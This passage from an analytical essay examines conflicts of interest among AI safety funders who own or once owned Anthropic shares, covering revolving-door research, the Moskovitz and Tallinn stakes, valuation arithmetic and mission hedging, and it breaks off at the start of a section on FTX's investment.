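Carlsmith is a philosopher who led the team at Open Philanthropy that investigated the organization's main beliefs about AI, including how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. He now works at Anthropic on the constitution that describes how Claude, the company's main AI model, should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) gave an unusually full account of the case against his own move. He thought Anthropic was probably good for the world, but was less sure than he wanted to be.

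Some of the objections Carlsmith considered apply directly to funders. One is that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who care about AI safety, which could make others in the field reluctant to criticise the company. Carlsmith called this a real concern and said he was mostly "just biting the bullet". Another is that an employee cannot speak freely. He agreed to get Anthropic's approval for writing about his work there, but can publish on other subjects if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also tells its communications staff informally what he plans to write about AI. These terms are generous, but Open Philanthropy asked less of him. Its team wrote so that readers who did not trust its staff could check the reasoning.

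Carlsmith planned to live so that he would be comfortable if he quit or if his Anthropic shares fell in value, but he admitted that some risk of distorted incentives would remain. A commenter on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked why he was taking equity at all. The commenter thought that someone who helps decide how Claude should behave should not stand to lose a huge sum for saying so if they concluded that further training or release was unsafe.

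The commenter's argument is the stronger one. Living modestly means Carlsmith does not need the money, but he could still want it for himself or for causes he would like to support. Declining the shares would have been a simpler protection, though few employees of any company do so. Carlsmith pointed out that anyone with AI-related investments has a weaker version of the same problem.

### Two theories of the revolving door

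Carlsmith worked at a funder for almost seven years before Anthropic hired him, and Karnofsky for much longer. Nobody can tell from two careers whether the possibility of such jobs affected what they did there, but economists have studied the same question for government officials and have two main theories.

On the first theory, officials who hope for a job in the industry go easy on it so that future employers will like them, or at least not remember them as an enemy. On the second, officials compete for the same jobs by working harder and enforcing the rules more strictly, to show how good they are. For example, a law firm that defends companies against the government would like to hire the government lawyer who used to beat it in court.

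Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found support for the first theory at the US patent office. Patent examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent, and many later join the law firms that file the applications. The examiners granted well over 10% more patents to the firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other firms that the examiners might have joined, and it was strongest when firms were hiring, which suggests that the pattern did not arise only because firms hired examiners who already admired their work. Later inventors also cited the resulting patents less often, which suggests they were of lower quality.

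deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, mostly found the opposite among lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices US financial markets. They followed the careers of 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. To measure toughness, they looked at how much of investors' losses the commission recovered, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether it named the chief executive as a defendant. Lawyers who went on to private law firms had generally been tougher, though some parts of the data pointed towards leniency.

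The two results are compatible if the effect depends on what a future employer can see and values. A trial lawyer's victory is public and demonstrates a skill that defence firms pay for. An examiner who rejects a weak application also shows competence, but mainly to the firm that was denied the patent.

### What carries over to grant officers

AI companies seem to value knowledge of AI risk. Carlsmith's best-known work was about how AI systems might seek power or deceive the people training them, and Anthropic hired him, more likely because of that work than despite it. This fits the second theory. But a grant officer can be very critical of AI in general without ever criticizing the company that might hire them. A long report on catastrophic risk may help someone get a job at Anthropic, but funding a campaign to stop Anthropic from training its next model probably won't.

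Grant officers also differ from patent examiners in that the company is usually not the applicant. Anthropic will probably never hear that an officer turned down a proposal from one of its critics, but an approved grant may appear in a public database with a description. An officer who wants to stay on good terms with the company therefore has little to gain from any particular refusal but may have something to lose from a well-publicised approval. Any bias would probably make officers more cautious about funding the loudest critics.

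The rewards can be far larger than in government. Amodei's total in the prospectus includes about 264,500 options and stock units that belong to Karnofsky, who had worked at Anthropic for less than two years. At $83 each, they would be worth up to $22 million, minus the cost of exercising the options. Karnofsky is not a typical recruit, and the share price rose enormously in that time, but other grant officers can see these figures in the prospectus.

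A bias as large as the one at the patent office would also be almost impossible to detect in AI safety grants. Suppose officers normally approve half of the proposals that would trouble a frontier company, and the hope of a job there lowers that rate by 15%, to 42.5%. Researchers would need about 690 decisions by officers who hoped for such a job, and 690 by officers who did not, to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators recommended 88 grants in their 2025 round, and few of those would have troubled any company.

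The studies of officials are a reason to take the worry seriously, but they can't settle it, because a grant officer's motives may differ from an examiner's. Many people join safety funders because they fear what the companies are building. That fear could make them harder to tempt, but it could also make a job at the company they consider most careful feel like a continuation of the same work, which is roughly how both Karnofsky and Carlsmith describe it.

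### Whether a small field needs people who know both sides

Defenders of these ties usually argue that few people understand frontier AI, so a funder that avoided everyone connected to a company would make worse grants. This was largely true in 2017.

The defence is now weaker for general expertise, because safety funders have since trained many researchers and the largest funder can easily afford some good advisers with no company ties. But good grantmakers are still scarce, as Muehlhauser has argued, and some knowledge exists only inside the companies. Their employees work with models that outsiders have not seen, and Carlsmith gave closer contact with the reality of AI development as one of his main reasons for joining a company. This knowledge also goes out of date quickly, so a former employee is not a full substitute for a current one.

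Every company role in the table is at OpenAI or Anthropic, and none is at Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Karnofsky's career advice would make the distribution more lopsided. He told 80,000 Hours that perhaps eight or nine in ten talented people who care about safety should go to the most responsible company they can find, and the rest to the others. There are decent reasons for this, since it rewards companies for behaving well and people tend to do better work among like-minded colleagues. But if most of them choose Anthropic, funders will have friends there and know its rivals mainly through the news, so they could easily mistake familiarity with Anthropic for evidence that it is safer.

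People also sometimes use this defence to justify more than it supports. A funder that needs to know whether a proposed experiment would work on a frontier model can ask someone at Anthropic, publish the adviser's name and leave the decision to somebody else. It does not need the adviser to help choose which companies to fund or which critics to support. Once Berger was available to lead Open Philanthropy, it did not need a head who was married to Anthropic's president.

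## Safety funders as early shareholders in Anthropic

Karnofsky's family owns Anthropic shares because his wife co-founded the company. Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss charity, bought theirs in Anthropic's first large funding round. Together, these three funders provide most of the money for AI safety work.

### The 2021 round

Anthropic (2021) announced on 28 May 2021 that it had raised $124 million. Tallinn led the round, and the other investors it named were Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, James McClave and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Anthropic planned to spend the money on computationally intensive research aimed at making large AI systems easier to steer and understand. Dario Amodei expected to "concentrate on research in the immediate term", but he also said Anthropic wanted to build more capable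 systems and then deploy them.

Anthropic did not disclose the share price, how much each investor paid, or what rights came with the shares, which makes it hard to judge how much influence the investors gained. At least one later round included both voting and non-voting shares, so knowing an investor's percentage of the company would not be enough to work out their votes.

Groups of stockholders who have owned enough of Anthropic for long enough can go to court to enforce the agreement behind its Long-Term Benefit Trust. One outside critic worried that this was a loophole, but later heard that it is a normal feature of Delaware law and matters only if the trustees break the rules. The 2021 investors have owned shares for longer than almost anyone else, though some may own too little to use this right.

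Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research bought more shares in Anthropic's $580 million round in 2022, which Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX led. Anthropic did not name Moskovitz among that round's investors.

### How much of the field's money comes from these investors

Manifund's tally of AI safety funders includes three that get all or most of their money from investors in Anthropic's 2021 funding round: Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Macroscopic (formerly the Center for Emerging Risk Research). Together they gave about $474 million in 2025, or 84% of the listed total. Their expected share for 2026 is 63%. Both percentages slightly overstate the investors' share, because some of Coefficient's money comes from other donors.

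This concentration matters more than any one investor's holding. A group that wanted to publish damaging research on Anthropic in 2025 could have applied to Longview Philanthropy, which gave $60 million that year, or to a few smaller funders. Nearly all the other money came from people or institutions that had invested in the company. Those investors may have judged such proposals fairly, but an applicant who doubted that had few other funders to approach.

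Tallinn most closely resembles the invented case of Ana, who owns shares personally and has the final say on her foundation's grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators give him some distance from the choice of grants, but outsiders could not check whether the anonymous evaluators in 2025 had ties to Anthropic.

Tallinn's stated priorities include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches, all of which would probably cost Anthropic money. This is decent evidence that owning shares has not made him an advocate for the company. It is weaker evidence of how he would treat a proposal aimed at Anthropic alone, because rules that bind every company would hurt its rivals too. In 2026 Moskovitz became the fund's other large donor, so both of its main donors had invested in Anthropic's first round.

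### A charity with shares of its own

Tallinn and Moskovitz invested as individuals, while the Center for Emerging Risk Research invested as a charity. This gave it an institutional conflict of interest from the day it invested, because the money for its grants on AI risk depended partly on Anthropic's success.

Even a small stake in Anthropic could have come to dominate the charity's finances. The charity had about $200 million in total when it took the name Polaris Ventures in 2022. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) put Anthropic's value at $1.5 trillion at the offer price when it went public in November 2026. If the charity still owned 0.1% of the company then, its shares would have been worth $1.5 billion at that price, more than seven times its total assets in 2022.

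It is unclear how much of Anthropic the charity bought or whether it has sold its shares. The EA Forum's entry on Macroscopic lists Anthropic among its past investments, which could mean it has sold the shares or only that it bought them some time ago. Manifund expects Macroscopic's giving to rise from $30 million in 2025 to $100 million in 2026, all from its own assets. The increase could come from a large gain on Anthropic or from a decision to spend its savings faster.

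Macroscopic should publish whether it still owns the shares and roughly what fraction of its assets they make up. Its grantees could reasonably want to know whether their funder gains financially when Anthropic's value rises.

### Moskovitz as a private shareholder, 2021 to 2025

Moskovitz owned his shares privately for almost four years, while he and Cari Tuna were the main donors to Open Philanthropy. One defender of Open Philanthropy thought it "a big stretch" to call this a conflict of interest, because the investment had not gone through the organisation.

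That defence has some force for a donor who gives money and has no further role, but Moskovitz helped govern Open Philanthropy and could decline to fund what its staff recommended. The shares could distort his judgement whichever account the money for them came from.

The couple's money was also shaping AI policy at the time. The Washington Examiner, in *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, called Moskovitz a major investor in the 2021 round. It reported that Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of the centre's funding. At least one of the centre's project directors worked for the federal government while the university paid his salary, which the government reimbursed. From 2021, the centre depended on funding from a man with a private stake in one of the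 companies it might write about, though none of this shows that it favoured Anthropic, which did not exist when the grants began.

Moskovitz's Anthropic stake was small compared with the rest of his fortune. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz* puts it at $500 million at the time of the transfer in 2025. Bloomberg's estimate of his wealth fell by about $18 billion in May 2025, when it stopped counting his Facebook shares because recent filings no longer confirmed that he owned them. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*, a database of the foundation's tax returns, shows that Good Ventures received $1.9 billion in contributions in the year to June 2023. Someone willing to give away nearly four times the value of the stake in a year was probably not distorting grant decisions to protect it. Pride in having backed the company, or loyalty to its founders, seems a more likely source of bias than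 financial self-interest.

### Who received the shares

On the day Anthropic went public, The New York Times published an article on Moskovitz's misgivings, which Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, quotes at length. The couple's spokesman, Mike Levine, told the newspaper that they had transferred the stake to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not personally profit from selling it on the public market. He declined to name the nonprofit. (Longterm Wiki dates the transfer to November 2025. The spokesman was in a better position to know.)

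Kevin Bass, a critic who posts on X as kevinnbass (2026), had already named the Good Ventures Foundation as a recipient of the shares in September. He wrote that the shares had grown in value from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months and made up most of the foundation's portfolio. He used this to argue that Anthropic's success pays for much of the AI safety field.

The Good Ventures tax returns in ProPublica's database cannot confirm or refute Bass's account. These public returns, on Form 990-PF, list investments as well as grants, but they run only to June 2024, some months before Moskovitz and Tuna gave the shares away. In June 2024, Good Ventures had $7.94 billion in assets, and both Moskovitz and Tuna were directors.

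Kindora's *Good Ventures Foundation*, an automated profile for fundraisers, summarises a later return. Kindora labels it fiscal year 2026, but it includes grants for a MATS training cohort in the winter of 2024–25, so it probably covers the year to June 2025, when the transfer took place. The profile gives an unlabelled total of $10.1 billion that looks like the foundation's assets. If so, they had grown by about $2.2 billion in a year. A $500 million gift of Anthropic shares could account for part of that growth, but so could more Facebook shares or a rising stock market. The profile is only weak evidence of the transfer because it lists grants but not investments.

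By the same figures, if Bass is right about where the Anthropic shares are, they were close to half of Good Ventures' portfolio, so "most" is a little too strong. The $7.7 billion of shares would be 49% of the total if the foundation's other assets had stayed at their June 2024 level, and 45% if those assets were about $9.6 billion.

US tax law gives one mild reason to doubt that a private foundation holds the shares. Donors who give a private company's shares to a private foundation can usually deduct only what they originally paid, whereas a gift to a public charity can earn a deduction for the full current value. Shares bought in 2021 had risen so much that the difference would have been enormous. It may not have mattered to Moskovitz and Tuna, because the law also caps a donor's total deductions each year and they already gave away very large sums.

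"A nonprofit" could also mean the public charity or the advocacy organisation through which Coefficient recommends grants, or the host of a donor-advised fund. If Good Ventures has the shares, its tax returns should eventually list them, but the public may never find out if they are in a donor-advised fund.

Good Ventures is the most natural guess for the recipient, but this is unconfirmed. Levine's refusal to name the recipient is hard to defend, because the couple presented the transfer as a reason to trust them, and nobody can assess it properly without knowing who controls the shares now.

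### What the stake is worth

Anthropic was worth about $60 billion in early 2025, so a $500 million stake was about 0.83% of the company. The table multiplies that percentage by Anthropic's later valuations, as if the company had issued no new shares.

| Date | Value of Anthropic | Value of the stake before dilution |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | $60 billion | $0.5 billion |
| December 2025 | $183 billion | $1.5 billion |
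| February 2026 | $380 billion | $3.2 billion |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | $8.0 billion |
| November 2026, at the offer price | $1.5 trillion | $12.5 billion |
| November 2026, after the first day's trading | $1.76 trillion | $14.7 billion |

The December 2025 figure comes from Garfinkle's *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first* (2026), the February 2026 figure from Transformer, and the May figure from Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Raises at $965 Billion Valuation, Eclipsing OpenAI* (2026).

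Anthropic did issue many new shares, so the real values are lower. In May 2026 it raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, including the new money. The buyers received 6.7% of the company (65 divided by 965), and each earlier holder's percentage fell by 6.7%. The public offering raised more than $80 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, which reduced earlier holders' percentages by a little over 5% more. Together, those two sales cut the stake by nearly 12%, and earlier rounds and employee shares cut it further.

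If the total reduction was a quarter, the stake was about 0.62% of Anthropic by the time of the listing. It would have been worth roughly $9.4 billion at the offer price, provided the nonprofit had sold nothing. Fortune (2025) reported that Moskovitz and Tuna had given away more than $4 billion by November 2025. The investment, made through a round that raised $124 million in total, may now be worth more than twice that.

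Bass's $7.7 billion is 15.4 times the starting value of $500 million, and Anthropic's valuation had risen about 16-fold by May 2026. His figure is probably an estimate made by multiplying the old value by the rise in Anthropic's valuation, with very little allowance for dilution. It has the right order of magnitude, but it is not independent evidence of how many shares the nonprofit owns.

### What the transfer changed

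By Levine's account, Moskovitz and Tuna can no longer get richer from these shares. If so, personal profit from the shares can't explain what their foundation does about Anthropic. They sacrificed shares worth $500 million at the time, and on the estimate above they would otherwise have had another $9 billion or so by the listing.

After the transfer, their giving was still tied to Anthropic's fortunes. If the nonprofit pays for the same programmes, the transfer moved them from the invented case in which Ana owns the shares to the one in which her foundation does. Suppose it does pay for them, and that it has $9.4 billion of Anthropic shares. A 10% fall in the share price would cost it $940 million, nearly as much as Luke Muehlhauser expected Good Ventures to give for AI in all of 2026, and everyone who plans the budget would notice.

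TNW, a technology news site, argued in 2026 that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", meaning its funding rises and falls with the companies' value. This would be largely true of a foundation with half its assets in Anthropic, but it was not true of Open Philanthropy's early grants, which came from a Facebook fortune.

The size of the conflict depends on what it is measured against. In early 2025 the stake was a few percent of Moskovitz's personal fortune, but by the listing it could have been about half of Good Ventures' assets. By the test of how large the secondary interest is next to an institution's budget, the conflict may have become more serious after the couple gave the shares away. (Had they kept the shares, the private conflict would have grown too.)

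The remaining conflict could be much smaller if the nonprofit spent the money on something unrelated to AI safety, such as malaria nets, because its AI safety staff's budget would then not depend on Anthropic's value. Coefficient's October 2026 default of donating AI shares to the Against Malaria Foundation would have this effect for any Anthropic shares it covers. Selling the shares quickly could also reduce the conflict, but the law probably won't require the nonprofit to do so, because the limits on a private foundation's business holdings generally do not apply to a stake this small.

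No transfer can change the fact that Moskovitz also helped get Anthropic started. He attended board meetings as an observer and has known some of the leaders for years. Because he helped fund the company, he can take some of the credit if it makes the world safer, but he will also have contributed to any disaster it causes. People in that position often find it hard to conclude that they were wrong.

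### Moskovitz's call to slow down

Moskovitz seems to have doubts. "Cari and I invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing," he told The New York Times in November 2026. He said that AI was moving too fast and that Anthropic and everyone else at the frontier should slow down, and he had posted similar worries on social media. The newspaper also noted that he had backed OpenAI early on and fallen out with its leaders as it became more of a business.

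His statement does not support a further report that he sought to delay Anthropic's listing. He asked AI companies to slow down but did not mention the listing. A company could slow down or race whether it was public or private.

The statement is evidence against the view that the stake has kept him silent. If Anthropic slowed down, the nonprofit's shares would probably be worth less, yet he criticised the company by name on the day when investors were paying most attention. He no longer had private profits to lose, which made this easier, so the transfer may have helped.

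Still, Moskovitz risked little by asking every frontier company to slow down, because a general slowdown would hurt Anthropic much less than stopping alone. He also had little power to make it happen by the time he spoke. In 2021 his money was part of a $124 million first round for a new laboratory. By May 2026, each of the four lead investors in Anthropic's latest round had put in more than $2 billion, over sixteen times that entire first round. Anthropic no longer needed Moskovitz's money, and a holder of well under 1% of the shares cannot tell a company what to do.

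Moskovitz's grants are better evidence than his statement of whether the investment still affects him, because he can say that Anthropic should slow down and also decline to fund the people who are trying to make it do so. He and Tuna have far more influence over which of those people can afford to keep working than over Anthropic.

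## Should a safety funder own shares in a company it considers dangerous?

Jaan Tallinn is often criticized for investing in AI when it worries him so much. Safety funders have four main answers to this criticism. A shareholder may be able to influence the company, and a careful investor's money can replace a careless one's. The profits can pay for safety work. And AI shares should do best when AI advances quickly, which may be when safety work most needs the money.

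### Influence as a shareholder

Tallinn put more than $100 million into over 100 start-ups to try to steer AI towards safety, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023). Instead of taking a seat on Anthropic's board himself, he argued for Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, who he thought would represent his worries well, and Muehlhauser became a director. Tallinn later said on Steve Hsu's podcast that a seat would have been a conflict of interest and interfered with his work with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit he co-founded that campaigns on AI risk.

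In 2023 the institute organised an open letter that asked AI companies to pause for six months. Anthropic and the other AI laboratories Tallinn had funded did not sign it. Anthropic said it never signs petitions. Tallinn told Semafor that "Plan A failed", though he still thought Anthropic was far more safety-conscious than any other laboratory he had seen.

By April 2026 he expected his shares to give him even less say. He told Hsu that individual stakeholders had lost much of their influence as Anthropic grew, and that he could not make any company do something it did not want to do. He praised Anthropic for holding back its powerful Mythos model, which he called the first serious example of a company restraining itself, but said he had no direct part in that decision.

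Helping to choose a director was real influence, and lead investors in young companies can sometimes get it. That influence fades as the company finds richer backers, and a large holding then adds little. The economist Roth Tran pointed out in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2017) that, under the US rules of the time, anyone who had held $2,000 of a listed company's shares for a year could put a proposal to all its shareholders. Influence of this kind justifies only a small holding.

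### Taking the place of investors who care less

Tallinn told Semafor that his philosophy was to "displace money that doesn't care". If Anthropic was going to raise its first round anyway, it was arguably better for the money to come from people who would tolerate delays. He had the impression that the founders did not want venture capitalists' desire for profit to shape their early strategy.

In an online exchange before Anthropic went public, a critic told Tallinn that the company would have had a harder time starting without him and Moskovitz. Tallinn was sure it would have raised as much from venture capitalists, perhaps at a better price. He conceded safety-minded investors might have helped it recruit its first staff.

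If he is right that Anthropic could have raised the money from others, his investment did little to speed up AI. But that also weakens his other arguments. A company that can easily replace an investor has little reason to listen to one. The investors he displaced could also have put their money into another AI company with less interest in safety, so displacing them did good only if who owns Anthropic's shares matters more than where that money went.

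Tallinn's investment also looked like an endorsement, as Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI had, whereas a venture capitalist's would not have. The critic argued that investing also makes it socially harder to speak out against a company later. Tallinn agreed that investing signals approval. This had given him pause, and he had discussed it with two prominent AI safety researchers before investing. Another AI safety thinker had turned down the chance to invest in Anthropic, partly for this reason and partly because he feared becoming biased in its favour in his thoughts and speech.

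So even if others could have supplied Tallinn's money, they could not have supplied his reputation. The critic suggested that he publish his concerns about a start-up before investing, so that engineers considering working there knew what to watch for. Tallinn answered that outside AI he could not recall worrying that a start-up would do more harm than good, but he did not take up the suggestion. Publishing his concerns would have taken little effort and made his endorsement much less misleading. He has at least voiced doubts publicly since then, telling Semafor in 2023 that he wasn't sure Anthropic, or anyone, should be working on such dangerous systems.

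A broader problem with the argument that somebody else would have paid is that every investor can make it. Tallinn accepted that the criticism is fair if one is considering a policy for everybody in his position rather than judging a single purchase. The man who had declined to invest was less convinced, because he doubted that one person's choice tells us much about other people's. Roth Tran discusses a similar principle from the philosopher William Irvine, who rejects the excuse that a purchase is too small to matter if the same purchase by everyone would cause harm.

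In 2021 "everyone" was a small group, and the critic thought that people worried about AI should have agreed not to help another company get started. The critic recognised that this would have alienated Anthropic's founders and lost the group influence and profits. Tallinn had thought it was great to have a company focused on safety, but he also called it "proliferation", because one more competitor could speed up the race. He has since said that a world in which he declined to invest does not look obviously better to him. That seems an honest answer, but it does not show that the investment helped.

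### Earning money to spend on safety

Tallinn described his policy as roughly "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety", and said that Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute had done much the same. The simplest defence of this policy is that Anthropic's early shares rose far more than any ordinary fund. This defence relies partly on hindsight, since a funder who picked a different AI start-up in 2021 might have lost everything.

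Profits are useful only if spending them does more good than the investment did harm. The man who had turned Anthropic down was later asked about missing a 350-fold gain, and said he did not regret it because he found it hard to identify people to fund who he was confident would not make things worse. Tallinn shares some of these doubts. He told Hsu that much technical safety research had also helped make AI more capable, and that it is easier to be sure of having an effect than to be sure that the effect is good.

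Taken to its conclusion, this objection is an argument against all safety philanthropy, regardless of whose shares fund it. It is stronger against the second or third billion dollars than against the first few million, because a funder will usually support the projects it trusts most before the ones it is unsure about.

Tallinn admitted that his policy has a more practical weakness because shares in a private company are hard to sell. He called this a big constraint on his giving and said the policy would not work well if powerful AI arrived very soon.

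The 2021 returns don't help a funder decide whether to hold Anthropic shares today, because anyone can now buy the shares and the price already includes what investors expect from AI. A funder who wants them for profit needs a reason to think the market is still too pessimistic. *University Trustees Should Say No to Divestment* (Schanzenbach and Sitkoff, 2026) argues that universities should invest solely for risk and return, which would mean judging AI shares like any other investment. But for a safety funder, unlike a university, AI progress also determines how much its work is needed, and the fourth argument for owning shares depends on this difference.

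### Mission hedging

Before Roth Tran's paper, the debate was mostly over whether foundations should sell shares in companies they objected to, or ignore the objection and invest for the best return. She proposed a third policy, mission hedging, in which a foundation buys more shares in companies whose success makes its work more necessary. A charity that fights lung cancer, for example, might buy tobacco shares so that if smoking rises, it has more money for the extra work.

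In her model, a foundation starts with an endowment and chooses how to invest it. An unexpected event then changes both the returns and the amount of the harmful activity the foundation wants to reduce. Finally, the foundation spends what it has on reducing that activity. The benefit of moving a small amount of money from an ordinary investment to the objectionable company has two parts:

*benefit = covariance of the value of a dollar with the extra return + average value of a dollar × average extra return*

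The "value of a dollar" is how much good one more dollar does for the mission, and the "extra return" is how much more the company's shares earn than the ordinary investment. The covariance is positive if the extra return tends to be high when a dollar is especially useful. If both investments have the same average return, the second part is zero and only the covariance matters.

Mission hedging therefore works only if money does more good when the harmful activity increases. Roth Tran gives two ways this can happen. Each additional bit of harm may be worse than the last, as when a species loses the final part of its habitat. Or a fixed sum may solve a constant fraction of the problem. For example, an advertising campaign that persuades one smoker in fifty to quit helps more people when there are more smokers. Without such a link, the covariance could be zero or negative.

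She told the American Economic Association that hers was "a specific strategy for specific foundations," and she thought that selling oil shares could still be right for a university, whose mission isn't closely tied to the climate. An AI safety funder has a suitably narrow mission. Tallinn has made essentially her argument, saying that he gives more as his wealth rises and that the world needs his donations more if AI progresses faster.

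### A worked example

Suppose fast and slow AI progress are equally likely. A funder has $100 and can buy either an AI share that will be worth $180 if progress is fast and $40 if it is slow, or an index fund that will be worth $110 either way. Both are worth $110 on average, so the AI share has no advantage as an ordinary investment. The table shows the money in each case multiplied by the good that a dollar does in that case.

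| A dollar does three times as much good if progress is... | Investment | Good if fast | Good if slow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | AI share | 180 × 3 = 540 | 40 × 1 = 40 | 290 |
| Fast | Index fund | 110 × 3 = 330 | 110 × 1 = 110 | 220 |
| Slow | AI share | 180 × 1 = 180 | 40 × 3 = 120 | 150 |
| Slow | Index fund | 110 × 1 = 110 | 110 × 3 = 330 | 220 |

The AI share does better by 70 units if money is most useful when progress is fast, and worse by 70 if money is most useful when progress is slow. The investments are the same in both halves of the table, so the result depends only on when a dollar does the most good.

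The advantage is smaller for a funder who is unsure that money matters more in the fast case. At 75% confidence, the expected gain from the AI share is 35 units, and at 50% it is zero.

### Whether fast progress makes money more useful

Fast progress leaves fewer years for safety research. A researcher who finds a missing idea now then makes a bigger difference, because someone else is less likely to find it later. But money also takes time to use, since organisations have to hire people, those people have to do the research, and companies have to adopt the results. If AI goes from useful to uncontrollable in a year, a windfall in that year may achieve very little, while slow progress would give every grant time to produce results.

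This problem is worse if the funder can't sell its shares in time. In the favourable version of the example, 270 of the AI share's 290 units come from the fast case. The share then matches the index fund only if the funder has at least a 74% chance of selling it and spending the money before it is too late. Anthropic's listing raises that chance, but it doesn't speed up research.

One analyst has pointed out that a dollar is worth less when other safety donors are rich, and much of the field's money now rises and falls with AI companies. Suppose that other donors' wealth halves the value of a dollar in the fast case, from 3 units to 1.5, and that their lack of money doubles it in the slow case, from 1 to 2. The AI share then yields 175 units and the index fund 192.5. Safety work is still more urgent in the fast case, but the field already has plenty of money for it. This may be the strongest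 reason for a donor choosing now to buy something else, since so many other donors are already exposed to Anthropic.

The example also assumes that the share price follows AI progress perfectly. *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress*, a 2022 essay, tested this assumption with data from 2008 to 2021. Semiconductor shares had a correlation of 0.17 with performance on tests of AI ability, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, was 0.15, so semiconductor shares were barely a better hedge than the general market.

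The essay compares an AI hedge with a diversified portfolio of global shares and bonds, bought partly with borrowed money, and finds that the portfolio usually does better. If AI progress varies by about 15% a year, the hedge needs a correlation of at least 0.3 to beat the portfolio. If progress varies by 10%, the hedge needs a correlation of 0.5, which the essay treats as about the highest one could hope for. It gives a 70% chance that safety donors should not hedge in this way.

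These estimates are old for such a fast-moving field. In 2022 AI was a small part of Google's business, and there were few pure AI companies to buy. Anthropic's shares are now much closer to a direct bet on AI, so the correlation is probably higher. But their value also depends on Anthropic's own success, and it could lose customers to OpenAI or Google even if AI advances very fast.

In the worked example, the AI share's advantage is proportional to the correlation. It is 70 units at a correlation of 1, 35 at 0.5, and 14 at 0.2.

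### How large the side effects must be

The arithmetic so far counts only the shares' effect on the funder's finances. Owning them can also distort the funder's judgement, damage its credibility and make it easier for the company to raise money. The table shows how large each of these effects would have to be, on its own, to cancel the AI share's advantage in the favourable version of the example.

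| Side effect | If the share follows AI progress perfectly | If the correlation is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the good done by each grant dollar, because of worse judgement | 24% | 6% |
| Loss of credibility, expressed as grant money lost per $100 invested | $35 | $7 |
| Harm done by each extra dollar the company gets, if other investors would have supplied 90% of the money anyway | 7 units | 1.4 units |

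A funder would have to be badly compromised to do 24% less good, but not to do 6% less. Suppose grants that trouble AI companies account for 40% of the good a funder does. If bias leads it to replace 30% of those grants with less confrontational projects that are half as useful, it does 6% less good overall. Roth Tran warned in a footnote that staff might fight a company less hard if their salaries came from its shares.

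This kind of bias would also affect grants that the shares did not fund. If the funder keeps a tenth of its money in the AI share and the rest in the index fund, each $100 yields 227 units instead of 220, even with a perfect correlation. A 3% decline in the quality of all its grants would cancel that gain. A smaller holding probably causes less bias, but it also brings a smaller financial benefit, and outsiders may object to it almost as much as to a large one.

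Credibility matters more to some funders than to others. Roth Tran found that 64% of American private foundations received no donations in 2011, so most did not have to worry about putting donors off. Coefficient Giving increasingly advises donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna, and those other donors may want to know that its opinion of a company is independent. A safety funder also needs governments and the public to believe the research it pays for. Roth Tran suggests that a foundation can explain that it holds the shares as a strategy and not as a sign of support. This would reduce the appearance of endorsement, but it can't show that the funder's next decision about the company will be impartial.

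How much the company gains depends on how the funder buys shares. Money invested in a first funding round goes straight to the company, and under the table's assumptions, each $100 gives it $10 it would otherwise lack. With a perfect correlation, each of those extra dollars would need to do 7 units of harm to cancel the advantage, more than twice the good a safety dollar does even in the fast case. With a correlation of 0.2, each would need to do only 1.4 units of harm, less than the 2 units of good a safety dollar does on average. If Tallinn is right that Anthropic could have replaced all of his money, his investment did almost none of this harm.

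Buying listed shares from another investor gives the company no money directly, although heavy demand can raise the share price and make it cheaper for the company to raise more. Roth Tran cites a model in which a polluting company cleans up only if environmentally minded investors make up at least 20% of the investment in it. A fifth of Anthropic would have cost $300 billion at the offer price, far more than any safety funder has. A safety funder that buys shares on the stock market today therefore probably has a negligible effect on the company's access to capital, and the harms that matter are those to the funder's judgement and credibility.

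Moderate side effects can add up to a large loss. Even with a perfect correlation, making grants 10% less useful would remove 29 units of the AI share's 70-unit advantage, and a loss of credibility worth $10 per $100 would remove another 20. If a dollar does more good when progress is slow, the AI share is the worse choice even before counting these side effects, and only very valuable influence over the company could make it worth owning.

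Mission hedging makes the most sense for a donor who is confident that money will matter most if AI moves fast, can sell in time, and has no part in judging the companies. The largest safety funders are badly placed to meet the last condition, because much of the field relies on their judgement. If they want a hedge anyway, Roth Tran suggests buying related investments whose value rises and falls with the problem but which give the foundation no direct stake in the company it opposes. Shares in a broad group of chipmakers and data-centre owners would still lose value if governments slowed AI down, but they would give a grant officer much less reason to be lenient with Anthropic.

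## FTX's investment in Anthropic

Sam Bankman-Fried put far more money into Anthropic than any other early donor to AI safety, and prosecutors later traced that money to FTX's customers. He had founded both FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and Alameda Research, a trading firm that he presented as separate from FTX. In 2021 an Alameda subsidiary invested $500 million in Anthropic. A few months later the FTX Future Fund started making grants. When FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, the fund's grantees lost their funder, and a large block of Anthropic's shares passed to a bankruptcy estate.

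### The purchase

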